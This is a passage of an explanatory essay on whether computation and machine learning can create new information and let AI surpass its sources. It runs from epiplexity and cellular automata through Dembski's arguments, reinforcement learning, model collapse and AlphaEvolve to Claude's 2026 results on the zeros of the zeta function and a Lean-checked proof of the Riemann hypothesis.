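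With these definitions, computation can add information. A *pseudorandom generator* $G$ stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into a string of $n$ bits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses, except with a tiny advantage $\varepsilon(k)$. Finzi and colleagues consider an observer whose time can grow only as some fixed power of the length of the data. They prove that, for this observer, the string has more time-bounded entropy than the seed, and that the difference is greater than

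$$n - k - n\varepsilon(k) - c$$

bits, where $c$ is a constant. For example, if a generator turns 256 bits into a million and the advantage is negligible, the time-bounded entropy grows by nearly 999,744 bits. Shannon's entropy stays at 256 or less.

The proof assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. More importantly, the theorem is about apparent randomness, and Finzi and colleagues also prove that the output of these generators has almost no epiplexity, so the theorem doesn't explain what AlphaZero learned. Their theorem about structure is much weaker. It shows, under a similar assumption, that for some sources epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data, which they call a very modest amount. The evidence that computation can create a lot of structure comes from experiments.

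### Three rules for a row of cells

In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so a rule is a list of eight digits:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
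|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule's number is its eight digits read as a binary number. By Kolmogorov's measure, the three rules are equally unpromising as sources of new information, because the starting row and a rule's eight digits determine every later row.

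The researchers ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained neural networks of the type used in language models to predict the last row from the first. They then estimated how much structure and how much randomness the networks found.

Rule 15 yielded very little of either. It gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps just shift the row 48 places, and the networks soon learned this. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress and predicted the last row no better than chance. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, and the estimated epiplexity was high. This rule produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a network that recognises them can predict part of the result.

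Rules 30 and 54 differ in only two of their eight digits, yet the networks could learn nothing from what rule 30 produced and a lot from what rule 54 produced. This makes it hard to argue that the structure was already present in the rule in any useful sense. The result for rule 30 applies only to these networks, though, and a different program might find patterns they missed.

A further experiment with rule 54, now run for 64 steps, compared networks that predicted the last row directly with networks that wrote out every fourth row on the way. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and they learned more structure as their computing power grew. Above a certain level, the networks that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. These networks had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it.

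So a more powerful observer may need to know less. In chess, too, a player with unlimited time needs only the rules, but AlphaZero needs its millions of numbers to judge positions it cannot play out to the end.

### Learning more than the source contained

Finzi and colleagues go further and argue that a model can learn more structure than there is in the process that generated its data. They quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A reader who can predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective story must have worked it out from the clues, whereas the author could have chosen the murderer first and added the clues afterwards.

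They tested a simple version of this. A program creates a table that gives, for each of eight symbols, the chances of what comes next, then uses it to write a sequence of 512 symbols. A network sees the sequence and the table with some rows missing. To predict well, it has to look up the rows it has and estimate the others from the symbols so far. The program never estimates anything, but the network learned both lookup and estimation, since its predictions became about as good as the two methods together allow. Estimated epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when all or none were.

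The network and its training method are also part of the total cause, but no one wrote the estimating method into them either. Finzi and colleagues also think it likely, but have not proved, that no fixed limit relates the structure in a model to the length of the program that generated its data.

### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from neural networks. The easiest method uses a network's errors during training. Suppose a network's errors on five batches of data are 100, 80, 65, 55 and 50 bits as it learns, and the finished network's error would be 50 bits on each. The differences are 50, 30, 15, 5 and 0, so the estimate is their sum, 100 bits. The estimate is near zero for random data, because the errors never fall, and low for very simple data, because they fall at once.

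This method is only a rule of thumb, because it subtracts one upper limit from another and the difference need not be an upper limit on anything. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since partly justified it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, where they prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the average of this difference is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe the trained network.

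In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter method, which the cellular automaton experiments used. A student network generates its own practice examples, a teacher network picks which to use, and the code records only the picks. Anyone with the code can repeat the student's training, so the code's length is an upper limit on the information in the student. Finzi and colleagues found that the rule of thumb usually gives a figure several times larger, but both methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

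Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is useful. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, called the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks largely untested. They trained networks on five kinds of text and found that those trained on text with higher epiplexity had higher average scores on seven other tasks (a correlation of 0.88, though from only five data points). When they used epiplexity to choose training data for a larger network, its average score was slightly higher, at 43.3 per cent, than with the best existing method (42.8) or no selection (42.2).

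More computation does not always add structure. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that estimates of epiplexity fluctuated during a language model's self-play instead of rising steadily. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own questions and answers for 15 rounds, and its accuracy peaked in the fourth. They counted the model's most frequent answer to each question as correct, whereas in chess the rules decide who won.

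### "Conservation of information"

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, is a leading supporter of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. He and the engineer Robert Marks have developed the most detailed mathematical argument that searching cannot create information. Show notes for a podcast interview with Dembski, Intelligent Design the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), state in terms close to Descartes's that the information in a search comes from sources that already existed and does not appear from nothing.

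Let $p$ be the chance that a blind search succeeds and $q$ the chance that a better-informed search does. Dembski and Marks call

$$\log_2 \frac{q}{p}$$

the *active information* of the better search. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes and a searcher may open only one. A blind guess succeeds with a probability of $p = 1/1024$. A map that correctly narrows the choice to eight boxes raises this to $q = 1/8$, so it supplies $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits of active information.

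In *The Conservation of Information*, Dembski (2006) asks where the good search came from. If someone has to find it, this "search for a search" may be no easier than the original problem. In the example, there are 128 possible maps, each marking a different group of eight boxes, and only one is right. A searcher who picks a map at random and then a box from it succeeds with a probability of $1/128 \times 1/8 = 1/1024$, the same as without a map. More generally, if the available searches succeed with an average probability of $p$, then at most a fraction $p/q$ of them can succeed with a probability of $q$ or more. Picking one of those takes at least $\log_2(q/p)$ bits, which equals the active information gained.

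The arithmetic is right, and Ashby would have agreed, since he also held that selection needs information. But in his chess example the information comes from the games, not from the designer. A searcher who notices footprints leading to one group of boxes gets seven bits without picking a map at random, and whoever trained the searcher didn't have to know about the footprints.

Dembski makes the corresponding claim about evolution, writing that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information". A Darwinian can accept much of this, since which animals survive does depend on their surroundings, but nothing in those surroundings had to contain instructions for making an eye.

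AlphaZero is a similar case. Each of its 44 million games of chess ended in a win, a loss or a draw, so the results carried at most 1.6 bits per game, or about 70 million bits in total. By Kolmogorov's measure they added almost no information, because they followed from the rules, the program and the seed. But no one could have predicted them without playing the games, so they were new information to any real observer. Conservation of information therefore applies, if at all, to the total cause, and does not limit how far a machine can surpass its designers.

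### Averaging over all possible problems

Dembski's argument also draws on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These state that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, provided they never test the same candidate twice. *The Law of Conservation of Information*, an article in the Christian magazine Salvo, connects the theorems with Dembski's principle, and its subtitle claims that Darwinian evolution is impossible if information theory is right.

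Suppose four boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, which makes 16 possible arrangements. A searcher opens two boxes and finds a 1 in each. Four arrangements are still possible, and the next box contains a 1 in two of them. Whatever the searcher has seen, the next box is equally likely to contain a 0 or a 1, so no strategy for choosing boxes is better than any other.

Now suppose neighbouring boxes match nine times in ten. After the searcher finds a 1, a neighbouring box has a 90 per cent chance of also holding a 1, and a strategy that uses this will beat one that does not. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this search.

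Averaging over all possible problems gives almost all the weight to problems like the list of coin tosses, which have no pattern. Actual problems usually have some pattern. An eye with a slightly deeper pit usually sees about as well as before, or a little better, and a chess position with an extra queen is usually good for the side that has it. Evolution and AlphaZero depend on such regularities. The original theorems also do not cover self-play in general. In 2005, Wolpert and Macready showed that when players train against one another to produce a champion, some methods are better than others even on average over all possible problems.

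Dembski can ask why the world has so many regularities to exploit. In his terms, a world that is easy to search is itself a good map, and something must have selected it. He describes his method in *Nature's Missing Law of Information* as a way of tracking where such information comes from. But to calculate how many bits the selection took, we need to know how likely a regular world was. Treating every conceivable world as equally likely is an assumption, and nobody has observed worlds being drawn from such a collection. Devine adds in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design* that Dembski's procedure for detecting design rules out natural explanations before it rules out chance, although a law of nature may explain a surprising result.

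Even if Dembski were right that the regularities need a designer, that designer would be whoever made the laws of nature. A chess program can find regularities in chess that the engineer who wrote it neither created nor knew about.

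## Language models and the skill of their human sources, 2023 to 2026

Language models seem to be the strongest case for the causal adequacy principle. AlphaZero trained without human games, but a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, and the longest stage of its training rewards it only for predicting that text. A perfect predictor of that text would write as people do, mistakes included, so it seems a model should at best equal its sources.

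*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the everyday claim that a thing cannot outdo its maker. If several experts answer the same questions and contribute equally to the training data, and a model reproduces exactly how often they give each answer, its average score is the average of theirs. With two experts who are right 60 and 80 per cent of the time, the model will be right 70 per cent of the time, so it cannot beat the better one. But a model can exceed its sources when the theorem's assumptions do not hold.

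### Averaging out errors

Three independent advisers who each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly do better by majority vote. The probability that all three are right is $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and the probability that exactly two are right is $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Von Neumann's three calculating machines gained reliability in the same way. If the advisers had all learned the same mistakes from the same teacher, the majority would be right only 70 per cent of the time.

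A language model can take a similar vote when it generates text. It gives a probability to each possible continuation, and a setting called the *temperature* determines how it picks among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each option in proportion to its probability, while near zero it almost always picks the most probable one. If chess players find the right move in a position 60 per cent of the time and scatter their other choices over many bad moves, a faithful imitator also finds it 60 per cent of the time, but one that always plays their most common move finds it every time.

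Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks on games from the chess website Lichess, using only players rated below a certain ceiling. The networks learned to predict the next character in written records of the games, and had neither a board nor the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot.

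A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes such slips. They found that the stronger players' moves varied less, though they could measure this only in positions that many games share. They also warned that a model's ability to remove human errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

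Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea using invented facts, which could not have been in a model's earlier training data. Each simulated expert had a fixed share of the facts right and the rest wrong. When 100 experts each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The false answers varied from expert to expert, so the true one was usually the most common.

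Real people often share misconceptions, and a vote doesn't correct those. A model can still surpass each of them if people write mostly about what they know. For example, a lawyer might be right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 10 per cent of questions about codes, and a cryptographer the reverse. Each would score 50 per cent on an even mixture. If the lawyer writes 90 per cent of the legal text and the cryptographer writes 90 per cent of the text on codes, a model that only copies the frequencies of their answers scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, or 82 per cent. Zhang's theorem does not apply, because the experts do not contribute equally to every question. A model might also combine different experts' knowledge. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, the model could name the founder's birthplace when neither expert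 could.

In all these cases, a defender of the principle can fairly reply that the total cause is the whole crowd, which already contained the knowledge in scattered form. But the defender then has to give up the claim that a model can't be more capable than the most capable person it learned from.

### Predicting what the writer could not explain

People also record things they do not understand. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a hypothetical model that has only texts from before 1601 and must predict each entry in Tycho Brahe's journal. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the laws of its motion. To predict his entries, the model has to predict where Mars will be, including when it will appear to move backwards across the sky. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the model helps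 predict the planet's position, whether or not Brahe could have predicted it himself.

Brahe and Mars together caused the observations in Brahe's journal, so a model that learns from the journal learns from both.

However, accurate prediction does not always require understanding. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets for centuries using combinations of circles, which are the wrong shape. Yudkowsky and Soares note that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. More accurate records make such substitutes harder to sustain. Johannes Kepler gave up a circular orbit for Mars because it missed some of Brahe's positions by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the moon's width, and he knew that Brahe's observations were more accurate than that. The example is a thought experiment, so it shows that the goal of predicting people does not limit a model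 to what people know, but not that any particular model will get further. Yudkowsky and Soares judged in 2025 that existing models had not quite reached that point, but the mathematical discoveries of 2026 have made that judgement out of date.

### Training on checked answers

Developers now usually follow prediction with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. In a common method, the training then strengthens or weakens attempt $i$ in proportion to

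$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right ones score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every $r_i - \bar{r}$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

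This is selection of the kind Ashby described. The theorem about imitation no longer applies, because the model is not copying anyone's frequencies. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model new abilities or only brings out those it already had as a *base model*, before the training.

Most of the evidence uses a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ on each try,

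$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1 per cent but a pass@256 of 92 per cent. Pass@256 can therefore fall while a model improves by the ordinary measure, pass@1. A base model might solve one problem 20 per cent of the time and a second problem 1 per cent of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 10.5 to 45 per cent, while average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

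Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The trained models did better when given few tries, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the base model was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's successful answers to 25 school arithmetic problems that it rarely solved, and found sound reasoning for 24. They concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems solved.

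Their conclusion depends on a realistic limit to the number of tries. A language model gives every possible string of text some probability above zero, so with enough tries any base model would write a correct proof of any provable statement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that standard training of this kind cannot produce outputs whose initial probability was exactly zero. That restriction rules out almost nothing, just as the causal adequacy principle rules out nothing if a cause is said to contain whatever it can produce. It is more useful to ask whether training yields solutions that the base model would not have found in any realistic number of tries.

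### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but argue that the fall hides real gains. They followed problems that a base model had failed in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Their explanation is that most practice goes to problems the model already solves at least once in eight attempts. The model is almost certain to solve such a problem within 256 attempts, so more practice on it can't raise pass@256 but still narrows the model's range of answers. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, penalising the wrong answers, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

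A refined version of their method raised the score on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent. The contest has 30 problems, so this is a gain of only three. Scores on their other three benchmarks changed by less than half a point.

Others think the training stopped too early. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, showed that the expected change in a model's preference for an option is proportional to the option's current probability. The model's preference for familiar successful options therefore grows first, while its preference for a better but rarer option hardly changes. Once the familiar options approach their ceiling, the rare one can gain at their expense. Training may therefore narrow what a model can do at first, then widen it if continued for longer. Their analysis mostly covers a single choice,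 not a long chain of reasoning.

The clearest evidence of new methods comes from a small artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a network from scratch to apply rules one at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it only for reducing long strings to the correct single letter. The hard problems were too long to finish one rule at a time within the space allowed. In 1,024 tries, the base network solved 17.5 per cent of 80 problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved hard problems within 16 tries. It had learned to merge steps, for instance going straight from "bae" to "a". The researchers had generated all its earlier training data, so they knew the data contained none of these merged steps, and they could check that the steps were valid.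 They found a similar result with an existing language model that simplified logic circuits.

Such training still needs a model that occasionally succeeds at the start. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved a test problem that combined them. Reinforcement learning then improved only one model, from zero to 48 per cent, and Qu found that this model had occasionally solved some of the practice problems beforehand. After seeing 100 worked combinations, one of the other two went from 6 to 45 per cent. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same need for a few combined examples. Aristotle said that someone learning the harp must have some part of the skill from the start, and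 this seems to be true of these models.

Cai and colleagues used a stronger model to supply the first successes that the student model lacked. In each of three rounds, the stronger model wrote solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond what the student could solve, and reinforcement learning followed. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, partly because of the stronger model's solutions, while ordinary training lowered it by half a point.

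Results from late 2026 still differ between tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that learned to write precise specifications of what programs should do. With 256 tries per problem, it solved 96.3 per cent, against 85.7 per cent for the model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved more problems in 64 tries than its trained version did. It calls this result "decisive", but the evidence is a single experiment, costing about three dollars, on one base model.

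Training can raise accuracy through small changes to a model's output. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied 120 AIME problems on which training had raised a model's accuracy from 10 to 19.3 per cent. They had the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next words differed, about 4 per cent of the time. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent by itself. Making the base model favour its most probable answers recovered nothing on these problems, so training had done more than increase the model's confidence.

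The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common, and that it can build on them to reach solutions that were out of practical reach. Making rare successes common can be enough for a model to outperform its human sources. A base model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries usually can't identify the successful try, and the person who wrote the checker may be unable to solve the problem at all.

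### Weak teachers

In a related experiment in December 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a weaker teacher model, about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than its teacher on language tasks, and it came close to GPT-3.5 when the researchers also trained it to favor its own confident answers. The gains were much smaller at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from text, so training on the weak teacher's answers mainly taught it which of its abilities to use.

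Moses Charikar and colleagues explained part of this in 2024. They proved that, in a simplified setting where the student is able to represent the truth,

$$\text{student's error} \leq \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement between them}.$$

The teacher's error, the student's error and the gap between student and teacher are all average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 10 and the trained student still differs from the teacher by 3, the student's error is at most 7. The student improves on the teacher because it doesn't copy mistakes that don't fit what it has already learned.

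### Training without human data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used no human text in training. They started with two networks with random weights, a *generator* and a *learner*. In each round, the generator proposed short programs in a very simple programming language, a computer ran them, and the learner practised predicting the bytes they printed. The researchers rewarded the generator for programs whose output would push the learner further in the directions in which it had recently been improving. They did not reward difficulty alone, because random bytes are as hard as possible to predict and the learner can learn nothing from them.

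They then tested the learner on real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its errors fell predictably as they spent more computing power $C$, following the curve

$$L(C) = E + AC^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the average error, $E$ is a floor and $\alpha$ determines how fast the error falls. The values of $\alpha$ were similar to those for models that train on real data. Programs drawn at random from the same language helped much less. Within 512 rounds the generator had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, while 164 million random programs contained none of these. Later generators also produced data with higher epiplexity. After seeing a few examples, the learner could reverse a string with almost perfect accuracy.

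Human choices still played a part. The researchers picked the reward after trying several, and they tuned some settings by testing on web text and DNA. Networks trained on artificial grammars that people had designed did better on text and code than the self-taught networks. The self-taught networks were also tiny, with fewer than 25 million adjustable numbers. However much computing it used, training from nothing could not teach them facts about the world, such as who Tycho Brahe was.

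### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output can also make it worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline *model collapse*.

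When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. A word that appears once in every thousand words on average has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a thousand-word sample. A model that learns only from that sample cannot learn the word, and neither can the models that follow it. Low temperature, which helped the chess networks beat their sources, speeds up this loss because it discards rare options straight away.

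Keeping the original data largely prevents collapse. Shumailov's team found only minor damage when a tenth of the original text stayed in every generation's training data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error grows to ten times the original after ten generations if each generation's data replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times if the data accumulates.

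An outside check can also help, because it adds information that the model's output lacks. The rules of chess determined who won AlphaZero's games, and Cowsik's learner trained on what programs printed rather than on its own guesses. Wang's team trained a model on its own questions and answers without such a check, and the model stopped improving early.

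## Search programs and open problems in mathematics, 2022 to 2026

*AI Ascends — But Not Above Its Teachers*, the 2025 Mind Matters article that credited only people with narrowing a search, states what would count as machine originality, which people who doubt that machines can be original seldom do. Its "true, inarguable benchmark of creativity" is solving long-open problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis. It added that no AI had independently solved any major open problem, which was fair at the time.

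Open problems in mathematics are a good test of a program's originality. Nobody could have put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into a program, for example, because nobody has found one. Mathematicians can also check a proof without agreeing on whether the program that wrote it can think.

The article also argues that faster hardware cannot extend what machines can do, because modern computers compute only what a Turing machine of the 1930s could compute in principle. That is true, but this limit excludes no theorem that Lean can check, since even a short program could generate all of them given enough time.

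### The Lovelace Test

The article sets a further condition, the Lovelace Test, which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed in 2001. A program passes if

1. it produces some output,
2. the output comes from a process that the program can repeat, not from a fluke such as a hardware error, and
3. the designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced it.

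Whether a program passes the test depends almost entirely on what counts as an explanation. An engineer can explain any output of a language model by listing the additions and multiplications that produced it. If that is enough, no ordinary program could ever pass, however good its output. If the engineer has to explain why the model produced one idea rather than another, nearly everything a large model writes passes, even when the writing is bad, because nobody can yet trace an answer in full through billions of learned numbers.

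The open problems are a better benchmark than the test, which also depends on how much the designer knows rather than how good the output is. An unchanged program could pass and later fail because someone had published a better way of analysing it. Mind Matters paraphrases the test as requiring an output beyond the programmers' "intent or explanation", which is even easier to meet, since any software bug goes beyond what its programmer intended.

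### Programs that search for programs

AI first made progress on open problems where a computer could score every attempt. One such problem is how few multiplications it takes to multiply two matrices (square tables of numbers). There is sometimes a way to save one. Multiplying the complex numbers $a+bi$ and $c+di$ seems to require $ac$, $bd$, $ad$ and $bc$, but

$$ad + bc = (a+b)(c+d) - ac - bd,$$

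so three multiplications and some extra additions are enough. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar trick for 2×2 matrices, which takes seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the trick at both levels takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications instead of 64.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications as a one-player game and learned to play it by AlphaZero's method. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices in 47 multiplications, but only in an arithmetic where $1+1=0$. FunSearch (2023), also from DeepMind, used a language model to write short programs. One of them built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, three positions wide in each dimension, with no three points in a line (counting lines that wrap round the edges). The previous record was 496.

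AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended this approach to longer programs. It works in a cycle:

1. A person writes a starting program and an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and scores it.
2. The system picks some high-scoring programs from its collection and shows them to a language model.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator scores the changed programs.
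5. The system adds the promising ones to its collection and returns to step 2.

This is Ashby's method with a language model in place of his random source. Random changes usually stop a program from running at all, whereas a model trained on a lot of code proposes many sensible changes. The evaluator discards the rest.

AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods. The improved program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. The saving compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. For matrices with about a million rows, ten levels of blocks would take 19 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. A method from 1970 needs only 46 for a 4×4 matrix, but it can't be applied to blocks because it relies on $xy = yx$, which fails for them. DeepMind also tried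 AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other open problems. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

Nobody at DeepMind, and nobody whose code the model had learned from, knew how to multiply these matrices using 48 scalar multiplications. But people chose the problems and wrote the evaluators, and the method needs problems on which a program can score partial success. The Riemann hypothesis isn't such a problem, because a failed proof usually gives little indication of how close it came.

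### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers $s$ greater than 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function, $\zeta(s)$, to complex numbers $s$, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 he conjectured that, apart from some well-understood cases called trivial, the function equals zero only on the *critical line*, where the real part of $s$ is ½.

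The zeros determine how much the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, about 130 fewer than the estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million cannot exceed about 550, and this limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

For a century mathematicians worked on the more modest question of what share of the zeros they could prove to be on the line. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) recounts the history. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many are on it, and Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share are. Norman Levinson raised the proven share to more than a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey to more than two fifths in 1989. By 2026 the record was 41.6 per cent.

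In August 2026 Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, raised it to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, called subagents. Two developed the main ideas, 13 fed ideas to those two, 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper.

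The result builds on an argument that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. A zero can be repeated, as $x^2 = 0$ has the solution $x = 0$ twice, and a zero that isn't repeated is called *simple*. Let $m$ be the number of times each zero occurs, and let $N$ be the total up to some height, counting repeats, so that the values of $m$ add up to $N$. Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and showed that, apart from an error that becomes negligible,

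$$\sum m^2 \leq \tfrac{4}{3}N.$$

The quantity $2m - m^2$ is 1 for a simple zero and never positive for a repeated one. Adding it up over all the zeros therefore gives at most the number of simple ones:

$$\text{simple zeros} \;\geq\; \sum (2m - m^2) \;\geq\; 2N - \tfrac{4}{3}N = \tfrac{2}{3}N.$$

Montgomery needed the hypothesis to ensure that the terms in his calculation were positive. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, which names Claude as its author, does not assume it. The paper puts all the zeros into one algebraic expression, where those off the line introduce negative terms, and uses a general inequality to limit their number. This shows that at least two thirds of the zeros are both simple and on the line. A better choice of functions in the calculation raises this to 67.25 per cent.

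| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Jarred Sumner | Chose the Riemann hypothesis, asked for a second attempt, and sent encouragement such as "keep going" |
| Earlier mathematicians | Montgomery's argument, recent work on using his techniques without the hypothesis, and a paper by Enrico Bombieri from 2000 |
| Claude | Turned to the related problem, combined the earlier results, found the inequality, proved the theorem, searched 54 papers for earlier versions, and drafted the paper |
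| Other Anthropic staff | Two mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a short version for experts, and another colleague worked with Claude on a version in Lean |

Sumner's encouragement contained no mathematics, though without it the work would have stopped after 650 failures. The result follows from earlier papers, so a defender of the causal adequacy principle can more plausibly say that those papers already contained it. But most theorems that people prove also combine earlier ones. Specialists had the same papers, and James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told Howlett in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which this result seemed to provide.

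Maynard also saw no way to get from this method to the full hypothesis. Even a share of 100 per cent would not be enough, because there could still be infinitely many exceptions. In the same sense, non-squares make up 100 per cent of whole numbers, although there are infinitely many squares.

### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August result, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

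Checking the proof did not require anyone to understand it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, reports that experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. According to the paper, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that the code's final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independently written programs also checked the steps, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

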